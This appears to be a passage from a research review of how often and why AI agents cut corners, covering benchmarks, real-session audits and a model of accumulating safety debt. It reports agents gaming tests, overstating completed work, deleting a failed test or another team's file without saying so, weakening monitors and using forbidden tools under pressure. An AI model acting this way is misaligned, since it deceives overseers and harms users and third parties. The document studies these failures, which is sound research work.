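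| Class of failure | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation failure | The submitted work is broken or wrong | 41.6% |
| Time-out | Time runs out before a clean submission | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | The agent games the tests | 15.4% |
| Premature termination | The agent chooses to stop before the work is complete | 7.6% |
| Poor self-verification | The agent's own tests miss the fault | 4.0% |

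The last two classes, premature termination and poor self-verification, correspond roughly to the rival explanations. In the example of premature termination, Claude Opus 4.7 saw that its compiler passed 778 of 780 visible tests and knowingly submitted it as final with two failures. In the example of poor self-verification, the same model ran 34,212 tests of its own without a failure, but those tests accepted cases that the official tests were designed to catch.

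The 7.6% and 4.0% figures don't show that knowing stops are twice as common as honest errors, because each failure gets only one label and broken work takes precedence over early stopping. An agent that abandons a broken program can therefore count as an implementation failure. The judge also found some weakness in the agent's own testing in 524 of the 526 cases, and Desai and colleagues warn that a signal present in nearly every failure does little to distinguish one from another. They used a single model as judge and didn't measure whether another model would have chosen the same labels.

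*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness outside software. It examined 800 attempts by research agents at scientific projects and sorted the failures into 45 patterns, which it traces to a missing ability to check results against the evidence, revise them and question the chosen approach. The paper attributes the problem to the models because the patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why models from different companies share the problem. They could all lack the same ability, or they could have learned the same habit because the companies train them in similar ways.

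### Do agents fail at random?

A learned preference for stopping might be expected to produce the same failure again and again, while confusion might produce a different one each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistently models fail. Several of them worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and they presented the paper at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave the same model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

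error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter of individual attempts around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance, and it runs from 0 for perfectly consistent errors to 1 for perfectly inconsistent ones.

For a coding task, the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. Take a single test that an agent passes with probability p, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Its average squared error is 1 − p. The squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is

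p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

An agent that never tests the backup has an error-incoherence of 0 on that requirement, while one that skips the test half the time has 0.5.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held across science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. It also held when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task, though both groups scored about equally well. Larger models failed more consistently on easy questions and somewhat less consistently on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

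That conclusion weakly favours misjudgement over habit, but the measure doesn't correspond closely to either. Training changes how likely an action is, so a learned habit could make an agent skip a test 40% of the time, and the formula would count this largely as variance. A misjudgement can also be consistent across runs, as when every run relies on the same wrong log. The permission failures in *BABA-Bench* were mostly consistent. When a model missed a permission in a case, it did so in at least two of its three runs 68% of the time.

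RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that an error caused by lack of ability is different from one caused by a tendency to pursue the wrong thing, although both can count as bias. He adds that error-incoherence is a share and so does not measure the size of the error. A nearly perfect model can score as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. The single-test formula supports this point, since raising the pass rate from 50% to 90% also raises error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.9. A co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper replied that the team agreed with some of the criticism, including that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications.

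A second forum post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, suggests that the link with long reasoning may come from the questions. A short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two answers, while a longer one can lead to many, whichever model is reasoning.

*The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes systems that stay consistent with themselves while their outputs drift away from reality. Kinne has a commercial interest in the point, as the founder of a method for detecting such drift, but it fits Kimi's console well, where the agent's model and its circuit agreed with each other even though the circuit was wrong.

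Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks probably involved little reward misspecification, meaning a gap between what training rewards and what its designers want. Where the gap is large, they worry that systematic errors would come to dominate as models improve. Weak graders create this gap, so the experiments' most important limit for the present dispute is that they leave out the conditions in which a learned habit should be strongest.

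### Experiments that could separate them

The most direct experiment would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that detects half-finished work and one with a grader that usually misses it. If the second copy stopped early more often on new tasks, training would be at least part of the cause. Questioning that copy afterwards would help show whether it had learned to hide omissions or had never learned to recognise them.

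An agent asked whether it left anything out should answer before doing any more work, because if it inspects its files first, it may only then discover the omission. Agents that did finish should be asked the same question. Suppose agents say they left something out in 80% of incomplete runs. If they say so in only 5% of complete runs, they probably know what they left out. If they say so in 75% of complete runs, they are mostly agreeing with a suspicious questioner.

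Some agents may also have lost track of a requirement. A forum post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, proposes restating the relevant information just before the agent makes its decision. If the database agent then ran the restore test, it had probably forgotten the instruction. But a reminder about one test also hints that someone may look for it, which could change the behaviour of an agent that had skipped the test out of learned habit. Repeating the whole original request instead would weaken the hint.

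## How short-sightedness is measured and how common it is

Researchers can count how often an agent cuts corners without knowing why it does. Some studies compare the record of what the agent did during a run with what it told the user in its final report. Others put agents under pressure, look for broken rules in work that otherwise succeeded, or examine sessions with real users. The rates they report range from below 1% to nearly 80%.

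Most of these studies count behaviour visible by the end of the run, such as a false report or a broken rule, and don't measure any later harm. Short-sightedness would produce such behaviour, but so would carelessness or confusion.

### Comparing reports with records

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, which checks an agent's final report against the record of its actions. For example, an agent is overclaiming if it says it read a file it never opened. The comparison does not require guessing the agent's intentions, and it works whether or not the agent's work is good.

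The agent has to review a large set of files and write a one-page brief. There are five such tasks, each with defects that the researchers planted:

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4, including full card numbers that the service stores and returns |
| Review a company's computing infrastructure | 100 | 1, a fraud alarm whose response is switched off |
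| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4, including a batch request that checks permission only for the first account |
| Vet a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 incorrect steps |
| Plan a software team's next block of work | 519 | 3, including a backup job that reports success while silently failing |

The files for every task fit in the models' context windows, so no agent had to skip files for lack of space. The prompts also asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review, which gave them an easy chance to admit gaps.

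Smyth and colleagues count a file as "touched" if at least one line that occurs in no other file appears in the output of the agent's tools. One such line in a search result is enough, but the file's name alone isn't. The rule is lenient because an agent may sensibly search a large collection instead of reading all of it. If any file remained untouched, an AI judge (Claude Opus 4.8) read the agent's reply and saved report alongside a list of the touched and untouched files. It labelled the run an admission if the agent disclosed the gap, an omission if the agent didn't mention it, and an overclaim if the agent claimed to have read untouched files in full. The researchers call both omissions and overclaims misleading.

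The study covered twelve models, with 20 runs per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of them, or 67.9%. In their reports on those 774 runs, agents overclaimed in 409, omitted the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. The reports were misleading, through overclaiming or omission, in 80.4% of incomplete runs and about 55% of all runs.

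The models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but it did not mention the gap in another 66%. Claude Opus 5 almost always made a statement about its coverage, but the statement was false in 59% of its incomplete runs.

More capable models finished more reviews. Claude Fable 5 touched every file in 47% of runs, compared with 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were more candid about incomplete reviews. If misjudgement were the whole explanation, one would expect stronger models to be better at noticing what they had left out.

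Agents missed 58.2% of the planted defects in runs where they overclaimed, about 1.8 times the 32.4% they missed when they had touched every file. The false claim probably didn't make the review worse. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to find. Whether agents reported a defect depended mostly on whether they had read the evidence. They reported 83.2% of defects when all the evidence had appeared in their tools' output, and 1.8% when it hadn't. A false claim causes harm afterwards, because a user who believes it has no reason to look for the remaining defects.

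Agents also missed defects in text they had read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the file with a faulty proof, in some runs it approved the proof, restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it instead of checking the one in the file. In that case, its error about the proof would be honest, but its claim to have checked each line would still be false.

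### When agents hand work to other agents

Some agents pass parts of a job to subagents, additional copies of a model that work separately and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 more reviews with six Claude and GPT models. They instructed the models to use subagents for substantial parts of the work in half the runs and not to use them in the other half.

| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
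|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation increases coverage without improving honesty. But the final row, calculated from their figures, shows that a user would receive a misleading report less often with delegation, because many more of the reviews were complete.

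The reviews that stayed incomplete may have had smaller gaps, which are easier to overlook. The main agent may also have repeated what its subagents told it. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In the database example, an agent could report a successful restore test because a subagent said it had run one.

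### Small jobs and cheap checks

The 55% figure applies to long and tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread out the evidence partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

Agents do much better on small jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave fourteen combinations of model and harness a small code repository, a one-line instruction and a shortcut that looked like finished work. In 12 runs each, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. The worst two, Codex and Gemini CLI, did so twice each.

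Coding agents also run checks that are expected and take little effort. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps of work for which the study could read their tool calls. The study still confirmed 13 overclaims across the four coding agents it tested, so running the tests didn't guarantee an accurate report.

This contrast fits the skipping inequality, in which skipping becomes more attractive as checking takes more effort. It also fits misjudgement, because an agent can more easily lose track of 519 documents than of a small repository.

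Comparing reports with records can also miss skipped work. An agent can touch every file and still skim, and in 17.8% of the OverclaimBench runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the distinct lines. The method also can't detect a skipped check that nobody asked for and the agent never mentioned. If the company had forgotten to request a restore test, the database agent could have skipped it and still written a truthful report.

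### Putting agents under pressure

Another approach is to give an agent a reason to break a rule and see how strong the reason has to be. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) uses 979 scenarios involving cyberattacks, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy themselves. Each scenario was combined with six kinds of pressure, including time limits and scarce resources, to make 5,874 tasks. The dangerous tools were simulated, so no harm could result.

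In each scenario the agent has a safe tool and a harmful one. The instructions state that either tool would complete the task, but they forbid the harmful one and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool then fails every time, with an error message that attributes the failure to the server. Meanwhile the agent receives increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. The run ends when the agent uses the harmful tool or the messages run out.

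The four models that Sehwag and colleagues examined most closely all used the harmful tool more often under high pressure than under none, though they differed in how quickly their use rose as pressure increased. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score of the four for choosing the harmful tool, at 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the warnings about the tool's consequences stayed the same.

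An agent that obeys the rules in this benchmark can never finish the task. The scores therefore measure how readily an agent breaks a rule to avoid failing, not whether it takes the quicker of two routes that both work. The safe tool has also failed more times by the time each new message arrives, so an agent may be responding partly to evidence that the tool will never work. The benchmark doesn't specify when the harm would occur, so the results don't show how much weight a model gives to later consequences. The models tested date from 2025.

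Pressure can also come from the harness. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) used prompts and the harness to make 12 open models persist until a task was complete, and found that this made them break more rules. The models broke rules found in the working environment more often than the same rules stated by the user. In most cases the agent had read the rule and written it down, so overlooking the rule can't be the usual cause. An agent that persists until the task is complete avoids stopping early, but it may skip a safeguard that blocks completion.

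### Whether the agent expects a human to look

The number of people watching is another kind of pressure, and Xinya Du varied it in *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?*, a preliminary study of 855 sessions. Late in November 2026, users had complained online that Claude was sabotaging machine-learning work. Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, gives an account of how Du tested this. Du kept the model and the tasks the same but gave the agent one of four descriptions:

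- the task alone
- the task, with a statement that the code would become training data for a new model
- the training-data statement, with a warning that no human would review the code
- the training-data statement, with a promise that a senior engineer would review every line and sign it off by name

In one set of tasks, the agent had to write faster code for graphics processors. The code passed if it compiled, gave the right answers on new inputs and ran faster than the original. With a limit of 60 minutes, about nine in ten attempts passed under every description. Sessions without human review took 25% longer and used 22% more turns. Those with the engineer's review were slightly shorter, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the other set, the agent had to find and fix a bug in a training script, and it succeeded in all 162 sessions.

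An agent that cuts corners when no human will review its work should finish sooner or do worse work, and Du found neither. This is moderate evidence against a strong effect of human review on these tasks. The scores covered only the finished code, so an agent could have skipped optional checks without affecting them, and a success rate of 100% can't show differences in quality. Even without a human reviewer, an automatic test could still score the code.

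The study also shows how a deadline can distort a comparison. In an earlier version with a 20-minute limit, the pass rate without human review was 25% lower than for the plain task, which someone might have mistaken for sabotage. A larger repeat found a smaller and inconclusive gap. Du notes that the short limit affected the descriptions unevenly, presumably because agents that work for longer are more likely to run out of time.

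### Broken rules in successful work

An agent can produce a correct result without taking the necessary safeguards. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens by giving agents 100 everyday tasks, such as checking a bill or planning a trip, using large collections of messy and sometimes contradictory files. Ten tasks have automatic tests. For the other 90, an AI judge applies 340 criteria for correctness and 381 for safety.

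The first version of ShellBench, in November 2026, covered 12 models. According to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026), agents failed a safety criterion in 2,589 of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, or 9.9%. The December version covered 19 models and 84,600 runs. Agents met every correctness criterion in 40,871 of those runs and failed a safety criterion in 4,560 of these, or 11.2%.

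The December figures also imply that agents broke rules in about 22.6% of runs that got something wrong, twice the rate for correct runs. A general lack of care would explain this better than agents breaking rules mainly to get the right answer, which might be expected to make violations more common in correct runs. However, difficult tasks could also cause both wrong answers and broken rules.

Two examples come close to short-sightedness. In one task, agents had to reconcile freight invoices, and 340 of 846 runs failed a criterion about payments. In the November version, the failures included recommendations to pay an invoice twice or to pay an inflated amount. Another task required a plan that allowed for collecting a child from school, and 646 of 846 runs failed this requirement. A plan that fails this way can look finished and cause trouble only later in the day. Koc and colleagues stress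 that they counted unmet criteria and did not measure harm.

The judge also makes errors. Human annotators confirmed 81 of the 84 safety passes they reviewed, but only 10 of the 17 safety failures, so some of the recorded failures are probably mistaken. The judge also passed some criteria it should have failed, and passes are much more common than failures, so the true rate could be above or below 11.2%. EconoTimes reports that when the judge assessed 40 unchanged submissions several times, six received both a pass and a fail.

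Koc and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the models did. For 18 of the 19 models, the share of runs that met every criterion was higher at the highest reasoning setting than at the lowest. Claude Sonnet 5.5's share rose from 29.8% to 48.9%, while Gemini 4 Carbon's fell by 4.1 percentage points. These figures combine correctness and safety, so they can't establish that shorter reasoning makes models less safe. *BABA-Bench* provides better evidence on this because it measured outcomes and compliance with procedure separately.

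Rates rise when designers add hazards to the tasks. In *OSGuard* (2026), agents that operate a computer reached their goal but broke an added safety constraint in 37.8% of runs, and did worst on tasks where they could overwrite or delete something. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites tests by Fan and colleagues in which 38–56% of successful runs by simulated household robots violated at least one safety condition. A robot might put a coffee pot on the burner as instructed but hit another object on the way. Poor control or perception explains a collision like this better than a preference for quick reward does.

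### Cheating on ordinary tasks

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a reward-hacking test that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and reports the average cheating rate over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%, while Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. The estimates are imprecise (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences in rank mean little, but errors of that size could not explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates.

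In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The agent completed its task immediately, and the other team would discover the loss later. This closely resembles the database case, except that the people harmed were not the ones who had set the task.

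The newest models from some companies cheat much less often than older ones. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. This is the best evidence here that training can reduce the behaviour, though a model could also score better by recognising the test. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which prevents developers from training on them but makes them hard for outsiders to assess. It pays for its public tests itself and sells private evaluations to AI developers.

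*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) is a narrower test that includes skipped verification among its shortcuts. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek took these shortcuts at rates ranging from 0% to 13.9%. Thaman also links tasks into chains and uses chain length to represent longer work. A longer chain gives an agent more opportunities to cheat, but it doesn't by itself delay the harm from cheating.

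### Auditing real use

Designed tasks can show what agents do in difficult situations, but not how often those situations arise. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, searched 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for two behaviours. One was overselling success, such as declaring an incomplete task finished. The other was monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a review or monitoring process without permission.

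An AI judge read each session and marked a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent or had significant consequences. In the public SWE-chat collection, it found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. Across both collections, each behaviour was severe in about 1% of sessions, so the figure of about 2% in Zhang's summary applies only to SWE-chat.

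One agent had to convert a set of integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. It deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. Its private reasoning mentioned the deletion, so this false claim is much harder to explain as misjudgement than those in OverclaimBench, where an agent might have lost track of which files it had read.

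Transluce's headline rates exclude milder overselling, and they probably leave out some severe cases too, because Transluce designed its judge to avoid false alarms about them. The difference between the collections is also a reason not to treat either as typical. Transluce's staff may set different tasks or supervise their agents more closely than the users in SWE-chat. Zhang advises against comparing models, because each one worked on a different, non-random selection of tasks.

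A larger audit by Tang and colleagues, *How coding agents fail their users* (2026), covered 20,574 sessions. Smyth and colleagues cite its finding that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of misalignment episodes. The share of sessions with an inaccurate report depends on how common those episodes were. If 10% of sessions contained one episode each, about 2.3% of sessions would include an inaccurate report.

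User reports have the same limitation. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which an AI classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking and 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the total number of sessions is unknown, so they can't provide a rate. Their one advantage over the other methods is that a user can file a complaint weeks after the agent finished. An auditor reviewing the database agent's session would find a skipped test, but only the company could report losing its records later.

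### Why the rates differ

| Study | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | Use of a forbidden tool under pressure, when the safe tool always fails | Up to 79% |
| Smyth and colleagues | A misleading report on an incomplete review | 55% of runs |
| Koc and colleagues | A safety failure in an otherwise correct run | 11% of correct runs |
| Gray Swan | Cheating on an ordinary task | 0.8% to 63%, depending on the model |
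| Zhang | Severe overselling in public coding sessions | 1.8% of sessions |

These figures can all be accurate because the studies count different things. A benchmark concentrates situations where an agent is likely to fail, while real use includes many quick jobs with nothing to skip. The studies also set different thresholds. OverclaimBench counts even a single undisclosed file out of 519, while Transluce's headline rate includes only blatant or consequential behaviour.

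A model could mislead users about most of its incomplete work and still do so severely in only 2% of sessions. Suppose one real session in ten leaves some of the requested work undone, 80% of the reports on those sessions are misleading, as in OverclaimBench, and a quarter of the misleading reports are severe. The rate of severe cases is then 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 2%. This is close to Transluce's rate for SWE-chat, but only the 80% comes from a study, and the other two inputs are assumptions.

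The age of the models matters too. PropensityBench tested models from 2025, and Smyth and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, which are older than the GPT-6.2 and Claude 5.2 models in Gray Swan's test. The newest models' low cheating rates don't show that their reports have become equally reliable, because an agent can obey every rule during a review and still exaggerate how much it read.

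The audit is probably the better guide for someone who gives agents short coding jobs, where severe problems are uncommon. OverclaimBench is closer to the situation of someone who asks an agent to review hundreds of files and relies on its summary, which is often misleading.

### Testing the effect of delay

None of these rates shows whether agents cut corners because the harm comes later. To test this directly, researchers could give agents the same task repeatedly and vary only when the harm occurs and how strong the grader is.

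In the database example, one version of the instructions could say that the company will wipe the old disk during the move, and another could say three weeks after it. In both versions the company would then depend on the backup, and a bad backup would lose the same records. A strong grader would search the agent's log for a completed restore test, while a weak one would read only the final report. The loss must not affect the score, even when it happens during the run. If it did, moving the harm earlier would also make the grader more likely to notice it, and the effect of timing could not be separated from the effect of detection.

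The table gives invented rates of skipping the test for three simple kinds of agent:

| Harm | Grader | Agent that follows the grader | Agent that neglects later harm | Agent that wrongly trusts the backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the move | Strong | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Three weeks later | Strong | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| During the move | Weak | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Three weeks later | Weak | 50% | 50% | 30% |

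Real agents would probably show a mixture. Researchers could estimate the effect of delay by averaging over the two graders, and the effect of the grader by averaging over the two dates. If delay raised the rate of skipping from 30% to 40%, an experiment with about 700 independent runs, divided equally among the four versions, would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level. That is fewer than Du's 855 sessions, but repeated runs of one task tend to resemble each other, so the researchers would need many different tasks.

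They would also have to make the later harm as certain as the earlier one. An agent might reasonably skip the test if it thinks someone will make another backup within three weeks, so the instructions should rule out another backup. Both versions should describe the harm in the same words apart from the date, because a more vivid warning could make the agent more careful. Changing what the agent reads about the grader would test how it responds to the prospect of being checked, but not whether weak grading in training had taught it to skip checks.

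None of the studies described here has run this test in full, though several cover part of it. Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about what the grader rewards. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Some of the experiments changed only the verdict on a teammate's cheating. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most copied one labelled as rejected, so seeing a teammate penalised was evidently a weak deterrent. When agents learned only that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy.

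A forum post, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, varied the seriousness of the harm and the degree of oversight, but not when the harm occurred. It found that training a model on harmless reward hacking made it more willing to cheat on tasks where cheating required causing serious harm and evading oversight, though the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced the result.

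There is therefore some experimental evidence for the effect of the grader, but this work does not test the effect of delay. Researchers could study delay alone with little effort by writing two versions of each task with different dates and counting the restore tests in the logs.

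## Whether omissions build up into a safety debt

Studies of how often agents cut corners treat each run separately, but in a company each run starts with whatever the last one left behind. If a database agent skips a backup test in March and files a false report, another agent may rely on that report in April and delete the old server. Omissions build up only if agents leave them faster than people and tools find and repair them.

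### From technical debt to safety debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992, in a report on software for managing investment portfolios. A team that releases rough code has working software sooner, as a borrower has money sooner. The interest is the slower work that follows until the team tidies the code. Cunningham thought a little debt was useful if the team cleared it promptly.

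In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google applied the idea of technical debt to machine learning. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) quotes their explanation that such systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code "plus an additional set of ML-specific issues". For example, the data a model depends on can change while the code stays the same. The paper reviewed 60 studies, found 31 types of debt in AI systems, and linked them to 6 safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. Software engineering researchers Jane Cleland-Huang and Michael Vierhauser extended the metaphor to unmet safety obligations, such as a known hazard that a project has yet to guard against.

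In *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, Wallich and Douglas (2026) define AI safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between a system's actual safety approach and the approach it needs. They argue that this debt is growing quickly in the most advanced systems because developers racing for new capabilities often choose safety measures that won't work on more capable and less transparent models.

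The costs of a safety debt can be divided into principal, interest and exposure. The principal is what it would take to close a gap today. Interest is the extra cost of leaving it open, for example because later work comes to depend on it. Exposure is the harm that could happen in the meantime, which depends partly on whether anyone can contain a failure in time. A debt with a small principal can still have a large exposure. With the numbers used earlier, the principal of the skipped backup test is 0.03, the cost of running it. The exposure is 0.2 × 50 = 10, because one backup in five is unreadable and losing the records costs 50.

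### Why safety debt is harder to manage

Wallich and Douglas give four reasons why safety debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt. One is that capabilities and uses shift unpredictably, so a safety gap can widen even if nobody neglects anything. For example, a company may have adequate safeguards for a chatbot, then find that the next model can operate the company's software.

Making up for skipped safety work may also require solving an open scientific problem. A programmer who leaves out a test usually knows how to write it later, but nobody has a reliable way to establish that a capable model would behave equally well if it expected no checks. A developer who postpones that work therefore can't predict how much effort it will take.

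An unsafe system largely harms third parties, who may be customers or strangers, whereas a team with untidy code suffers most of the resulting delay itself. Adversaries and AI systems may also exploit safety gaps.

The last two reasons also apply to some ordinary software. A security hole in an online shop mostly harms its customers, and criminals look for such holes. AI is more distinctive in that the system itself may find the gap. The late o3 checkpoint kept or broke its promise depending on what it had read about its grader, which is an early example of a model responding to what its overseers reward.

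### Debt in the work and debt in the safety case

An agent and its developer can each leave safety debt. The agent may leave code untested or claim to have reviewed files it never read. The developer can leave debt in the safety case, the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use, for example when an evaluation that was sound last year no longer fits the system.

Someone can repair an agent's omission by running the missing test, but repairing a safety case takes new evidence and sometimes a new method for obtaining it. A safety case can also go out of date even if every agent does its job perfectly, for example when a company gives the agents access to a payment system.

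Each of the two debts can increase the other. Suppose the company's safety case states that agents test every backup before moving a database, and cites the agents' reports as evidence. Each false report leaves the company with an unreliable backup and a false entry in the safety case. Because the record looks good, the company might then allow agents to move databases that matter more.

*Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) defines agentic technical debt as the liability that builds up when a team patches together the prompts, memory, tools and controls around an agent faster than it can validate them. For example, a team may keep adding instructions such as "do not promise refunds" until nobody can safely edit the prompt. A supplier's update to the underlying model can also change how an old prompt works, so the team's earlier tests may no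 longer apply.

Hydari and colleagues distinguish this stock of debt from a "stochastic tax", the recurring cost of monitoring, retries and human intervention that keeps an unpredictable agent within acceptable limits. Some of this tax remains even in a well-designed system, so a high monitoring cost doesn't prove that debt is growing. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026), by Tukur's group, adds that debts can spread between agents through shared memory and tools. It derives this by mapping the 31 earlier types of debt onto agent systems, and doesn't measure how quickly debts spread.

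### A simple stock model

An illustration with invented numbers shows what would make the debt grow. Suppose agents make 200 changes a week and 2% carry a hazard that nobody notices at the time. Four hazards then arrive each week, and the stock changes as follows:

stock next week = stock this week + hazards added − hazards removed

If 200 changes a week introduce 4 hazards, and reviewers remove a tenth of all remaining hazards each week, the number of hazards levels off at 40. If reviewers can remove only 4 hazards a week, the number stays constant until output grows. Doubling output to 400 changes a week would introduce 8 hazards, so the number would rise by 4 each week.

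| Hazards added each week | Hazards removed each week | Stock after a year, starting from zero | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A tenth of the stock | About 40 | Stays at 40 |
| 8 | A tenth of the stock | About 80 | Stays at 80 |
| 8 | 4 | 208 | Keeps growing by 4 a week |

The disagreement over whether hazards accumulate is therefore largely about how fast they are removed. Reviewers may remove more hazards as the number grows, because people come across them more often while doing other work. But if each hazard takes a fixed number of hours to find and fix, and the company has a fixed number of reviewers, removal can't keep up.

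Expected harm can grow faster than the stock of hazards. If each hazard has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure in any week, the growing stock in the last row would cause five or six failures in the first year and about 16 in the second.

Safety debt accrues interest when existing hazards create new ones. Suppose agents copy faulty code, so that each existing hazard produces 0.05 new ones a week. If 4 other hazards arrive and reviewers remove a tenth of the stock each week, the stock levels off at 4/(0.10 − 0.05) = 80 hazards, instead of 40 without copying. If each hazard produced more than 0.10 new ones a week, the stock would grow without limit, even though reviewers would remove more hazards each week.

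### Twice the output at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, and merging it adds them to the main code. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

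The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

But hazards can build up even if the share of pull requests containing them stays the same. The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, so a constant hazard rate of 2% would add 3.1 times as many hazards each week. Meanwhile, the number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%.

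If these figures have the same starting point, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose about 1.7-fold, and the number with no human review rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers partly filled the gap as their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%, but the study doesn't show how many hazards they caught. Human review grew more slowly than output, and the contribution of automated review is unknown, so the company falls somewhere between the two versions of the stock model.

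The rise in bug fixes adds to the uncertainty. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Developers could have been fixing bugs left over from earlier work or correcting new mistakes, and the researchers had no issue-tracker data to distinguish between them.

The fall in human review also affects the safety case directly. Any claim in it that people review nearly all changes would have become false during the study, even if all the new code was correct.

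The trend extends beyond this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on other pull requests. Overloaded reviewers would be expected to write fewer comments, though cleaner code could also explain part of the drop.

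### What reverts miss

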